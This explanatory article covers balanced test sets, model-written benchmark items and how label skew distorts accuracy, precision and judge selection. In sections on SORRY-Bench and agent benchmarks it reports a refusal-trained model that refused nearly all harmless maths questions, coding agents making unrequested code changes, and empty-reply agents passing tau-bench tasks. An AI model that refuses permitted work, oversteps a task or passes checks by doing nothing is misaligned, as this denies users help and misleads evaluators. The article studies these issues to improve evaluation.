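# Balanced test sets written by language models, and how skewed labels distort benchmark scores

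## What is a balanced test set, and how can one be made?

A balanced test set is a collection of test items in which each possible correct answer appears equally often. Researchers use test sets, called benchmarks once published for others to use, to measure how well an AI model does a task. They give the model each item and count its correct answers. Real-world data is rarely balanced. Most messages on a social network are harmless, for example, so a model that favours the answer "harmless" can score well even if it is bad at recognising abusive messages. One remedy, in use since about 2022, is to have a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) write new items until the counts are equal.

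Suppose a company wants to test a filter for harmful messages and collects 1,000 messages, of which 50 are harmful and 950 are benign. "Harmful" and "benign" are the two classes, or possible right answers. A message's label is the class that someone has recorded for it, which can be wrong. The prevalence of a class is the share of items that belong to it, so harmful messages have a prevalence of 5% here.

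### Scoring the filter

Suppose the filter flags 40 of the 50 harmful messages and also, by mistake, 95 of the 950 benign ones. If "harmful" counts as the positive class, every message falls into one of four cells:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (50) | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| Benign (950) | 95 false positives (FP) | 855 true negatives (TN) |

All the usual scores come from these four counts:

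- True positive rate (also "recall" or "sensitivity"): TP / (TP + FN) = 40/50 = 80%.
- True negative rate ("specificity"): TN / (TN + FP) = 855/950 = 90%.
- Accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly: (TP + TN) / 1,000 = 895/1,000 = 89.5%.
- Precision, the share of flagged messages that really are harmful: TP / (TP + FP) = 40/135 = 29.6%.
- Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates: (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%.

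A filter that never flagged anything would be right about all 950 benign messages and have an accuracy of 95%, well above the 89.5% of the filter that does flag some messages. That 95% is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A filter like this has a balanced accuracy of only 50%, the average of 100% on benign messages and 0% on harmful ones.

### Four ways to equalise the classes

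The simplest way is to discard items from the larger class. The company keeps its 50 harmful messages and draws 50 of the 950 benign ones at random. The filter should then classify about 40 of the harmful and 45 of the benign messages correctly, an accuracy of 85%. This matches the balanced accuracy on the full set, because accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal whenever the classes are the same size. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note this in *Balanced Accuracy*, where they argue for using balanced accuracy to choose between automatic judges.

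This method discards 900 labelled messages, which Collot and colleagues consider a waste of expensive labels. It also makes the result noisier. The typical chance error of a rate r measured on n items is √(r(1 − r)/n), so the error in the true negative rate rises from about 1 percentage point with 950 benign messages to about 4 points with 50. The error in the true positive rate stays at nearly 6 points, because that rate is still measured on the same 50 harmful messages.

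The rarest class can severely limit the size of a balanced test set, as a spreadsheet benchmark from Microsoft shows. In *Back to the Future*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2026) took finished workbooks from two public collections, removed elements such as formulas and charts, and had a language model write instructions for restoring them. This gave 2,977 tasks, each worded at three levels of detail, for a total of 8,931 queries. Formulas made up 67.5% of the tasks and pivot tables (summary tables that group and total the data) 0.8%. The researchers kept 150 tasks, or 450 queries. The classes here are kinds of task rather than correct answers, but the arithmetic of discarding is the same.

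| Kind of task | Share of corpus | Tasks in corpus (approx.) | Tasks kept | Share of benchmark | Score of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 67.5% | 2,000 | 62 | 41.3% | 65% |
| Conditional formatting | 22.7% | 670 | 30 | 20.0% | 36% |
| Charts | 8.3% | 245 | 35 | 23.3% | 57% |
| Pivot tables | 0.8% | 24 | 23 | 15.3% | 10% |

The task counts are calculated from the published percentages. The scores give credit for partly finished work and are for the model working through Excel's own macro language. The benchmark includes nearly all of the corpus's pivot-table tasks but only about 3% of its formula tasks. Exactly equal classes would have limited the benchmark to fewer than 100 tasks, which is probably why Uniyal and colleagues settled for what they call a near-uniform distribution. Balancing still lowers the model's average, from about 57% when the four scores in the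 last column are weighted by corpus share to 42% when they are weighted equally. But the 10% score for pivot tables is based on 23 tasks, and discarding tasks of other kinds can't make it more reliable.

Weighting avoids the waste, because the company keeps all 1,000 messages and counts each harmful one 19 times as heavily as each benign one (950/50 = 19). The weighted accuracy is (19 × 40 + 855) / (19 × 50 + 950) = 85%, the same as the balanced accuracy. *sklearn.metrics.balanced accuracy score*, a manual page for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, gives this equivalence. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) used weighting in a study of reasoning on true-or-false proof problems. In one of its test sets, only 14.3% of the statements were true, and the study gave the two classes equal weight afterwards instead of drawing a new sample. Weighting takes almost no extra work, but it makes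 the score depend heavily on the few items in the smaller class. In the running example, the result on one harmful message changes the balanced accuracy by one percentage point, while the result on one benign message changes it by about a twentieth of a point.

More rare items would help with that, but they are hard to find. According to *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), a shared task on detecting sexism online, the prevalence of abusive content in the wild could be as low as 0.1% or 1%. At those rates, the company would have to read between 90,000 and 900,000 randomly chosen messages to find another 900 abusive ones. Builders therefore search by keyword, community or user instead, but the search method affects what they find. A fixed list of toxic words yields a sample with little diversity, according to *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025).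 *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compares three collections of abusive posts and finds the most slurs and profanity in the one whose builders sampled by keyword from the start. Sampling at random first and then adding posts by keyword had a milder effect.

In practice, builders combine methods. For *LegalBench-BR*, Carvalho Neto (2026) collected Brazilian court cases from five areas of law, but 97% of the first 2,000 came from commercial law chambers. He added 1,454 more by searching for particular courts and subjects. Civil law still made up 52% of the corpus, so he discarded cases until the test set had 21 per class, or 105 in total. At that size, a single case changes a class's result by almost 5 points, and he lists limited statistical power among the benchmark's weaknesses.

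Some tasks allow an easy method that falls between collecting test items and writing them. If a test asks whether a proposed answer is right, and the source material includes both right and wrong answers, the builder can toss a coin for each question to decide which kind to attach. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) does this to offset benchmarks in which "correct" is the dominant label. The labels are then balanced on average but not exactly. With 1,000 questions, the number of right answers will typically be within about 16 of 500.

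The fourth way is to have a language model write the missing items. The builder doesn't have to search for items and can request any number for each class. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that each of its multiple-choice questions cost $0.005 and took 0.38 minutes to generate. If the same figures held for harmful messages, the company could get the 900 it needs for $4.50 in under six hours. However, filtering the generated items can make the counts unequal again if it removes more from one class than from another. In *BenchBench* (Zheng and Liu, 2026), several models wrote test suites to fixed quotas, and about 15,000 of the 16,700 items remained after filtering.

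An early and much larger case is ToxiGen, a set of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *TOXIGEN*, had the language model GPT-3 write the statements, giving it toxic examples to get toxic statements and benign examples to get benign ones. 50.1% of the statements are labeled toxic, based on which kind was requested. People who rated a sample of 792 found 30.2% harmful and another 4% ambiguous.

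### The mix of classes and the kind of item

A test set has two properties that are easily confused. The mix of classes, written p(y), is the probability that an item drawn from the set has class y. The makeup of each class, written p(x|y), is the probability of drawing a particular item x, given that its class is y. In the running example, p(y) is 5% harmful and 95% benign, while p(x|y) includes how many of the harmful messages are open insults and how many are veiled threats. Together the two describe the set completely, since p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x|y).

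In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) studied what they call label shift, where p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. Their motivating case is medical diagnosis, where an epidemic makes a disease more common but does not change its symptoms.

Random discarding and weighting produce a label shift and nothing else. The harmful messages are still the same harmful messages, and the benign ones that remain are a fair sample of those that were there. The true positive and true negative rates therefore stay where they were, apart from chance, and only the blend of the two changes. With π for the prevalence of harmful messages,

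accuracy = π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × true negative rate.

At π = 5% this gives 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 90% = 89.5%, and at π = 50% it gives 85%. Anyone who knows the two rates can calculate the result for either mix.

Balancing the set with newly written items can give a different accuracy from discarding or weighting. Suppose the language model writes 900 harmful messages that are all blunt insults, and the filter catches 98% of them. The company now has 950 harmful messages, of which the filter flags 40 + 882 = 922, and the same 950 benign ones. Accuracy on the new balanced set is (922 + 855) / 1,900 = 93.5%, whereas discarding and weighting gave 85% for the same filter. If the model had written subtler messages than real users send, accuracy would have been too low instead. Reweighting the classes can't correct the error, because the measured true positive rate has changed from 80%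 to 97%.

ToxiGen shows such a change on a large scale. Hartvigsen and colleagues wanted implicit statements, without profanity or slurs, and 98.2% of the set fits that description. They compare it with a Twitter collection that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, in which only 5.0% of the posts count as hate and only 30.2% are free of such words. At least two thirds of the non-hateful Twitter posts must therefore contain explicit language, whereas fewer than 2% of ToxiGen's benign statements do for every group. The builders balanced the classes and deliberately replaced the contents of both, since subtle toxicity is hard to find by scraping, but a score on one set does not predict a score on the other. Model-written text can also differ in unintended ways. According to the survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), it may be cleaner and more coherent than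 real posts, which contain typos and slang.

Of the four methods, writing new examples changes p(x|y) the most, but the others can change it too. A keyword search fills the rare class with messages that contain the keywords. Discarding examples also changes p(x|y) when the choice is not random. Carvalho Neto had a language model label his court cases and dropped the 573 of 3,678 for which it reported a confidence below 0.7. These were presumably the harder cases. Uniyal and colleagues chose their 150 tasks by a "lexicographic" procedure meant to even out the kinds of task while preserving their other properties. The aim is reasonable, but the procedure lacks the guarantee of a random draw.

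### From human-made to model-written sets

People were balancing test sets before language models could. In *Yin and Yang* (2015), they edited clipart scenes so that the answer to a yes-or-no question flipped. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) did something similar with photographs for the second version of VQA, a well-known benchmark of questions about images, because a model could answer "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" in the original and score 87% on them. Workers picked a similar photograph for which the same question had a different answer, and other workers supplied the answers. The answers in the new version were much more evenly distributed than in the original, though not perfectly. Once language models could write passable items on request, researchers began asking them for items with a given label. *On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation,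 Curation, and Evaluation* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives class balance and coverage as the main reason for that early practice.

Benchmarks now commonly include model-written material. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, sorted 14,767 papers that introduce or update a benchmark for language models. The share that used material from a generative model rose from 15.6% in 2022 to 37.6% in 2023 and 49.5% in 2024, then levelled off at 52.5% in 2025 and 51.3% in the first eight months of 2026. The small changes after 2024 may mean nothing, because a language model did the sorting and Wang manually checked only whether papers belonged in the collection, not whether the model had correctly identified their use of generated material. The figures also count every use of generated material, whether or not the test set was balanced. Most of these benchmarks are mixtures, since 79.0%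 of the 2026 papers used human-written or recorded real-world material.

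## How does a skewed test set overstate or hide what a model can do?

A model can have high accuracy on a skewed test set without being able to tell the classes apart. It can also be good at telling them apart and still score below a model that always gives the most common label.

A skewed test set can overstate or hide what a model can do because of the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. This baseline is 50% on a balanced set with two classes and 25% on one with four, but 95% on the company's 1,000 messages. A model's lift is its accuracy minus the baseline, so an accuracy of 90% is a lift of 40 points on a balanced yes-or-no test and −5 points on the messages.

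### High accuracy without lift

*Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt, 2024) introduces Tabula-8B, a language model built by training Meta's Llama 3-8B on millions of tables from the web. The model reads a table row as text and predicts a missing value. For example, it might predict whether a day had sun, rain or snow from the date, rainfall and temperature. Across 329 datasets, its accuracy without any solved examples averaged 17 percentage points above random guessing. With 1 to 32 examples, it was 5 to 15 points above XGBoost and TabPFN, two established methods for tables, which were given the same examples. Neither comparison includes the majority-class baseline, which always predicts the most common label.

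Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, added that baseline. They ran Tabula-8B on 165 of the datasets, with four solved examples before each question. On 65 of them, or 39%, the model had no positive lift. Some of these had impressive accuracies:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Majority-class baseline | Lift (points) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
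| Stroke prediction | 94.9% | 94.9% | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| Brain stroke | 95.8% | 95.9% | −0.1 | −0.002 |
| Bank loans | 87.7% | 91.9% | −4.2 | 0.105 |
| Uber data | 84.5% | 93.2% | −8.7 | 0.167 |
| Average of all 165 | 63.4% | 48.7% | +14.6 | 0.336 |

Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for agreement by chance. It is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the model's accuracy and p_e is the accuracy expected if its answers were shuffled at random among the items. A perfect model has a kappa of 1, and one that always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0.

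On the stroke prediction dataset, Tabula-8B had zero lift and zero kappa. Zero lift means that it gave as many correct stroke warnings as false ones. If it had given more than a few of either, kappa would have been above zero. The model therefore found almost none of the stroke patients, and answering "no stroke" every time would give the same 94.9% accuracy. Llama 3-8B without the extra training scored only 80.5% on the same data, but it may have recognised more strokes. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether it did.

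Most of the average lift of 14.6 points comes from one kind of task. In 46 of the datasets, the value to predict is a number, such as a share price, and the model only has to predict which quartile it falls in. The four classes are therefore almost equal in size, and the baseline is close to 25%. Median lift was about 33 points on these tasks, 2.5 points on the 64 yes-or-no datasets and −0.3 points on the 55 other classification datasets. The quartile tasks make up 28% of the datasets but, going by the mean lifts, account for about two thirds of the total lift.

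Gorla and Puduppully argue that even this lift is misleading. Many of the best results are for share prices, where the model must predict a day's closing price from a row that already includes the "adjusted" closing price, which is usually almost the same number. They also found test rows, with their answers, in Tabula-8B's training data. In all, 8 of the 10 datasets with the highest accuracy had some form of contamination. Equal classes gave these tasks a low baseline but didn't remove the leaks.

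As a further control, they trained Llama 3-8B on 50,000 general instructions without any tables. On the 119 datasets that are not quartile tasks, this model averaged 58.6%, compared with 63.5% for Tabula-8B and 47.7% for the original Llama. They conclude that the reported generalisation "likely" reflects flaws in evaluation rather than learned reasoning about tables. None of the five other influential publications they checked on such models reported a majority-class baseline.

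### What defenders of Tabula-8B could answer

On mildly skewed datasets, the baseline arguably has an unfair advantage, because it uses the most common class in the test set, which nobody knows without counting the test labels, while the model was given only four examples. This matters less for the stroke data. If the four examples are drawn at random, all four will be "no stroke" about 81% of the time (0.949⁴), and the model can match the baseline by copying that label.

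Defenders could also point out that the original claim was mainly a comparison with XGBoost and TabPFN, which were tested on the same skewed datasets. Gorla and Puduppully did not rerun those two methods, so they have not refuted that comparison. Part of the gap could still come from skew, because a language model may have learned from ordinary text that strokes are rare, and XGBoost can't learn that from a few rows.

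The two teams disagree about contamination. Gardner and colleagues had looked for overlap and found that it did not change their overall findings. Average accuracy was lower on the datasets that might have been in the training data. Gorla and Puduppully checked only the top performers for overlap, so they show that contamination exists but not how much it raises the average over all datasets.

A model without lift can still have skill. Only 12 of the 165 datasets have a negative kappa, so on most of the 65 datasets without lift, the model's answers agreed with the labels at least as often as chance would predict. On the Uber data, for example, the model scored 8.7 points below the baseline but had a kappa of 0.167. The lack of lift on 65 datasets is therefore weaker evidence against the model than it sounds, though none of this makes the 94.9% score on strokes evidence of skill.

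### Skill that accuracy hides

For a yes-or-no task with a rare positive class, there is a simple condition for beating the baseline. With π again for the prevalence of positives, the baseline is 1 − π, and a model's accuracy exceeds it only if

π × true positive rate > (1 − π) × (1 − true negative rate).

The left side is the share of all items that are true positives, and the right side is the share that are false positives. A model therefore has positive lift only if its precision is above 50%, meaning that more than half of the items it flags are positive. Many useful detectors don't meet that condition. For example, a screening test that finds most of the ill patients could be well worth having even if it raises two false alarms for each one it finds.

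Suppose the company tries a second filter, which finds 60% of the 50 harmful messages and lets through 95% of the 950 benign ones. Its accuracy is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 95% = 93.25%, which is below the 95% accuracy of a filter that never flags anything. On average, it flags 30 harmful messages and 47.5 benign ones. With that many false alarms, it would have to catch at least 48 of the 50 harmful messages to be more accurate than the filter that flags nothing.

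If the developers raise the true positive rate from 60% to 75%, the filter misses 12.5 harmful messages instead of 20, a large improvement for the people who would have received them. Accuracy rises by 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points, to 94%. The standard error of the accuracy, its typical chance error, is √(0.9325 × 0.0675 / 1,000), or about 0.79 points. The improvement is smaller than that, so a reader who sees 93.25% and 94% in a table of results can't tell whether the difference is due to chance.

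Comparing the two versions message by message would be more sensitive, because it removes the chance variation both share. But this requires the individual answers, and published tables often give only totals.

A small drop in accuracy on the larger class can also cancel the gain. If the true negative rate falls from 95% to 94.2%, the filter raises seven or eight more false alarms and its overall accuracy returns to about 93.25%. The two versions then have the same score, although one catches a quarter more harmful messages. Reporting the two rates separately, or averaging them as balanced accuracy, would show the difference.

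### How many rare items are enough?

Separate rates don't solve the whole problem, because the true positive rate is imprecise when the test set has few positives. For a filter that actually finds 60% of positives, the table shows the standard error of the measured rate and the range it would fall in about 95% of the time.

| Positives in the test set | Standard error | Likely range of the measured rate | Messages to read at 5% prevalence |
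|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 points | 30% to 90% | 200 |
| 50 | 6.9 points | 46% to 74% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 50% to 70% | 2,000 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 56% to 64% | 10,000 |

With 50 positives, even the jump from 60% to 75% is uncertain. If each version is tested on its own sample, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 9 points, so a 15-point improvement is only 1.6 standard errors. With 500 positives, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √10, to about 3 points. The same improvement is then about 5 standard errors, and few people would attribute it to chance.

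Some benchmarks have far fewer than 50 positive cases. Gardner and colleagues used at most 128 test rows per dataset to save computing time. In a random sample of that size from the stroke data, six or seven patients would have had a stroke. For a true positive rate of 60%, the standard error would be about 19 percentage points. The average over hundreds of datasets can still be precise, but the stroke result would give almost no information about how well the model detects strokes.

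These calculations assume that the positives in the test set are a random sample of all positives. Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance*, study what happens when they are not. In their bankruptcy example, small firms that fail often disappear from the records, while those that survive stay in them, so the recorded bankruptcies include too few small firms.

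Suppose, for example, that 80% of bankrupt firms are small, and a model detects 40% of small bankruptcies and 90% of large ones. Its actual true positive rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%. If only a quarter of the small bankruptcies stay on record but all the large ones do, half of the recorded cases are small, and the measured rate is 65%. Adding more records with the same skew would make the 65% estimate more precise but no closer to 50%. Giving bankrupt and non-bankrupt firms equal weight wouldn't help either, because the skew is within the bankrupt class.

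Hosseininasab and Shugan don't claim this is universal. They prove that one can't determine how strong the distortion is from the observed data alone, and in their experiments they create the distortion artificially in benchmark datasets. They recommend collecting a less biased test set where possible, for example by following up on cases that would otherwise drop out of the records.

### Equal topics with a single right answer

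Test sets can also be skewed by topic. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) examined ten earlier datasets of unsafe requests that researchers had used to test whether chatbots refuse to help. They had GPT-4 sort the requests into 44 topics and found that fraud was about three times as common as self-harm. This affects the overall score in the same way as a skew between classes. If a chatbot refuses 95% of the requests about fraud and 60% of those about self-harm, its average over the two topics is 86% when fraud requests are three times as common, and 77.5% when the two are equally common.

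Their own benchmark has 10 requests for each of 44 topics, or 440 in total. Many topics had too few usable requests in the earlier datasets, so the researchers wrote new ones. Refusal rates for more than 50 models of the time varied widely by topic. Nearly all models refused most requests for help with harassment, for instance, while only one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, consistently refused to give legal advice. Equal counts stop the common topics from dominating the average, but 10 requests are too few to measure any single topic reliably. A refusal rate of 80% measured on 10 requests has a standard error of almost 13 points.

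A benchmark can also balance its topics without balancing its labels. All 440 requests are unsafe, so the benchmark counts refusal as the safe response to every one. The prevalence of "should refuse" and the majority-class baseline are therefore both 100%, and a chatbot that refused every request, including safe ones, would get a perfect score. A separate test is needed to measure how often a model refuses requests it should answer.

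Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) produced a model much like that chatbot in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They started with a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses anything and trained it to refuse harmful requests. To keep it from learning to refuse everything, they mixed in harmless requests with helpful answers. They compared two sources for these harmless requests: a general collection of instructions, and harmful requests that GPT-4o had rewritten to be harmless, such as a question about getting documents from a filing cabinet legally instead of stealing them.

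| Version of the model | Unsafe SORRY-Bench requests it complied with | School maths questions it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.7% | 0% |
| Trained with general instructions | 1.4% | 95.8% |
| Trained with rewritten requests | 8.0% | 1.0% |

Judged by SORRY-Bench alone, the version that refuses nearly all maths questions is the best of the three. The version trained with rewritten requests is far more useful, although it still refused 56% of the harmless requests in another test. The researchers detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method can misjudge individual replies, but such errors are unlikely to explain a 95-point gap on maths questions.

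### Agents that pass by doing nothing

An AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks, doesn't choose from a list of answers, but one correct outcome can still be more common than the others in its benchmark. Sometimes that outcome is to change nothing. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, includes some deliberately impossible tasks, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The scoring program compares the final database with the correct one, which for these tasks is the original database.

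In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues report that an agent that only returns empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, had passed 35% of the airline tasks. Much better agents exist now, but the 38% still matters as a baseline because it depends only on the benchmark. It is like the score a classifier gets by always guessing the most common label, although fewer than half of the tasks call for inaction. A low score can also hide skill, since the GPT-4o agent may have completed many bookings, which an agent that returns empty replies can't do.

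*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) confirms the flaw for the shop tasks. Its test fed an empty record of actions to the official scoring program, which accepted it for 5 of 115 tasks (4%). The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, has 50 airline tasks. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release still scores them by checking the final database and any information the agent had to give. An empty run can therefore pass any airline task in which the right actions leave the database unchanged and the agent has nothing specific to report.

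Builders can try to catch this in advance. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes scoring programs automatically. If a new program accepts the untouched starting state as a success, the system tries once to write a better one. This check works when the agent has to change something. When the agent should decline a request, the database should stay unchanged, so the program needs other evidence, such as what the agent told the customer.

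Benchmarks for fixing software bugs usually have the opposite skew, because every task calls for a change to the code. In real projects, some bug reports describe problems that someone has already fixed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test set of 200 tasks that needed no change. The five models tested made unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases, a weakness that can't appear in a benchmark without such tasks. When told to reproduce the bug first, the agents made fewer unwanted changes, but they also began to leave half-fixed bugs alone. The 200 tasks alone could not have revealed that side effect, because an agent that never edits anything would pass them all.

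*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 model-written pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should decline. To decline, the agent has to refuse openly or ask for clarification, because stopping silently doesn't count. The main score is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores 0%.

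On average, the 17 models tested were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of the tasks they should decline. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.7% and 43.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.5% and 79.0%, so which of them has the higher overall accuracy depends on the share of tasks to decline. Gemini 3 Flash would lead by 89% to 77% if that share were only 5%, but Claude Opus 4.7 would lead by 78% to 68% if it were half. The two would tie at about 30%.

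## Which score suits which mix of labels, and when is an equal split wrong?

Balanced accuracy on a skewed set estimates the same thing as accuracy on a balanced one, so a builder might report balanced accuracy instead of balancing the set. Collot and colleagues argue for this score in their work on judges, the models or people that decide whether each of a chatbot's responses breaks a rule. Developers compare chatbots by how often a judge flags their responses, so the choice of judge can determine which chatbot looks safer.

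### How a judge shrinks the difference between two models

Suppose a chatbot breaks the rule in a share x of its responses. The judge flags some of these violations, at its true positive rate (TPR). It also flags some harmless responses, at its false positive rate (FPR), which is 1 minus the true negative rate. The share of all responses that it flags is

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x).

If another chatbot's true share is higher by Δx, the judge measures a difference of

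Δy = (TPR − FPR) × Δx.

With a judge that has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, a true gap of 10 points therefore appears as 7 points. Statisticians call TPR − FPR Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so both measures always rank judges in the same order. Neither depends on how common violations are in the labelled set that developers use to test the judges, because TPR and FPR each concern only one class.

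In one of their examples, two judges each assess 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged (TP) | 63 | 47 |
| Violations missed (FN) | 20 | 36 |
| Harmless responses flagged (FP) | 133 | 69 |
| Harmless responses let through (TN) | 784 | 848 |
| True positive rate | 75.9% | 56.6% |
| False positive rate | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| Precision | 32% | 41% |
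| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.7% | 74.6% |

F1 is a common compromise between precision and the true positive rate. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so it ignores true negatives. Judge B has the higher accuracy and F1, but judge A preserves 61% of a true difference between chatbots, compared with 49% for judge B. Both judges are less accurate than always choosing the majority class, which would be right 91.7% of the time, another sign that accuracy is a poor guide here.

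A judge that approves almost everything can also have high accuracy when most outputs are correct. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes judges that recognised over 96% of correct outputs but fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. If 5% of the outputs are incorrect, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% has an accuracy of about 92% and a balanced accuracy of 60.5%.

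Collot and colleagues also simulated choosing among three judges 100,000 times. Each simulation had judges with random error rates and five chatbots that broke the rule in 1% to 50% of their responses. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of chatbots in the right order. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy, 61.7% for F1 and 33% for picking at random. The simulation drew both error rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. Real judges are seldom that bad, so the margins between the scores could be quite different for them.

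A higher J also doesn't guarantee a better comparison, because false alarms add noise. In another of the paper's examples, 200 of 1,000 responses are violations. Judge C flags 50 violations and 20 harmless responses, while judge D flags 40 violations and nothing else. The paper treats judge C as better because it has the higher J, 0.225 against 0.200. But the chance variation in the share flagged, y, is proportional to √(y(1 − y)), which is 0.255 for judge C and 0.196 for judge D. Dividing J by this noise gives 0.88 for C and 1.02 for D. If the responses are independent and the chatbots' violation rates are near 20%, judge C would need about a third more responses than judge D to detect the same difference.

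At a violation rate of 8.3%, this ratio is almost equal for judges A and B (1.55 and 1.53). Judge A is ahead when violations are common, and judge B is ahead when they are rarer. Balanced accuracy is a good default for choosing a judge, but it makes sense to calculate this ratio too when the behaviour is rare.

### The same two judges on 500 and 500

If judges A and B kept their error rates on a set of 500 violations and 500 harmless responses, judge A would be right about 807 times and judge B about 746 times. Judge A would also have the higher F1 (0.80 against 0.69). At these error rates, judge B is more accurate only when violations make up less than about 27% of the set.

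The objection to balancing is therefore right about the ranking. Balanced accuracy puts judge A ahead on the original 1,000 responses, without anyone having to discard or write responses. But it can't make up for a shortage of violations. Judge A's 6-point lead depends largely on 83 violations and is less than two standard errors. Builders who want to be sure which judge is better need more violations, whichever score they report.

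Accuracy on the skewed set can also identify the better judge to use as a filter. Per 1,000 responses, judge A catches 16 more violations than judge B and raises 64 more false alarms. Judge A is therefore the better filter only if missing a violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If both errors are equally bad and violations stay at 8.3%, judge B is better, with 105 errors against 153. If only 1% of responses were violations, missing one would have to be about 36 times as bad as a false alarm before judge A was worth using.

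Choosing a filter by balanced accuracy implicitly sets how much a missed violation counts relative to a false alarm. With 917 harmless responses and 83 violations, each missed violation counts about 11 times as much (917/83). That weight may be too high for spam and too low for threats of violence. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy can have lower precision, and that some safety teams mainly want to catch as many violations as possible.

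### Precision when positives are rare

Precision matters to the people who have to read what a filter flags. With π for the prevalence of positives,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Take a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, applied to 100,000 messages:

| Prevalence | Harmful messages flagged | Benign messages flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
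|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% | 95% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% | 95% |

The bottom two rows are realistic for abusive content online. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, a moderator would read about 54 flagged messages to find one that is harmful, even though the detector looked excellent on the balanced set.

Errors of this kind are hard to measure, because finding the false alarms requires labels for everything flagged. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case where those labels exist. A program had searched stock-index futures prices for sudden moves that might mark an economic announcement, and official calendars show when the announcements took place.

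| Times searched | Number | Prevalence of announcements | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays (employment reports) | 200 | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 (inflation reports) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 18.3% |

Someone who had checked the program only on the first two groups would have expected a precision of about 95.5% on the third. The formula gives 17.7%, close to the actual 18.3%. Huang and colleagues used the third group's own true positive rate in the formula, so this was not quite a forecast. That rate was about 66%, compared with 90% for the Federal Reserve meetings. With the average rate from the other two groups, the formula would have given about 20%, still far closer to the actual precision than 95.5%.

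The meetings also show why a set with few negatives is a poor test. All 140 were real announcements, so the program could not raise a false alarm, and its perfect precision gave no information about the false positive rate.

A balanced set often has too few negatives to show how precise a detector will be when positives are rare. Suppose 0.1% of messages are harmful and two detectors both catch 95% of those. If their false positive rates are 0.1% and 0.5%, their precision in use is 49% and 16%. On a set of 500 harmful and 500 benign messages, the better detector would have only about a 40% chance of raising any false alarms and the worse one would raise 2.5 on average, so the test could easily fail to separate them. A builder who cares about precision at low prevalence should make most of the items benign messages, which are also easier to collect.

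### Converting a score to the real prevalence

Someone who has only the published precision from a balanced set, P, can still convert it:

precision at prevalence π = π × P / (π × P + (1 − π) × (1 − P)).

For P = 95% and π = 1%, this gives the same 16% as before. If the test set was not balanced, it is easier to work with odds. The odds that a flagged item is positive, precision / (1 − precision), change by the same factor as the odds that any item is positive, π / (1 − π).

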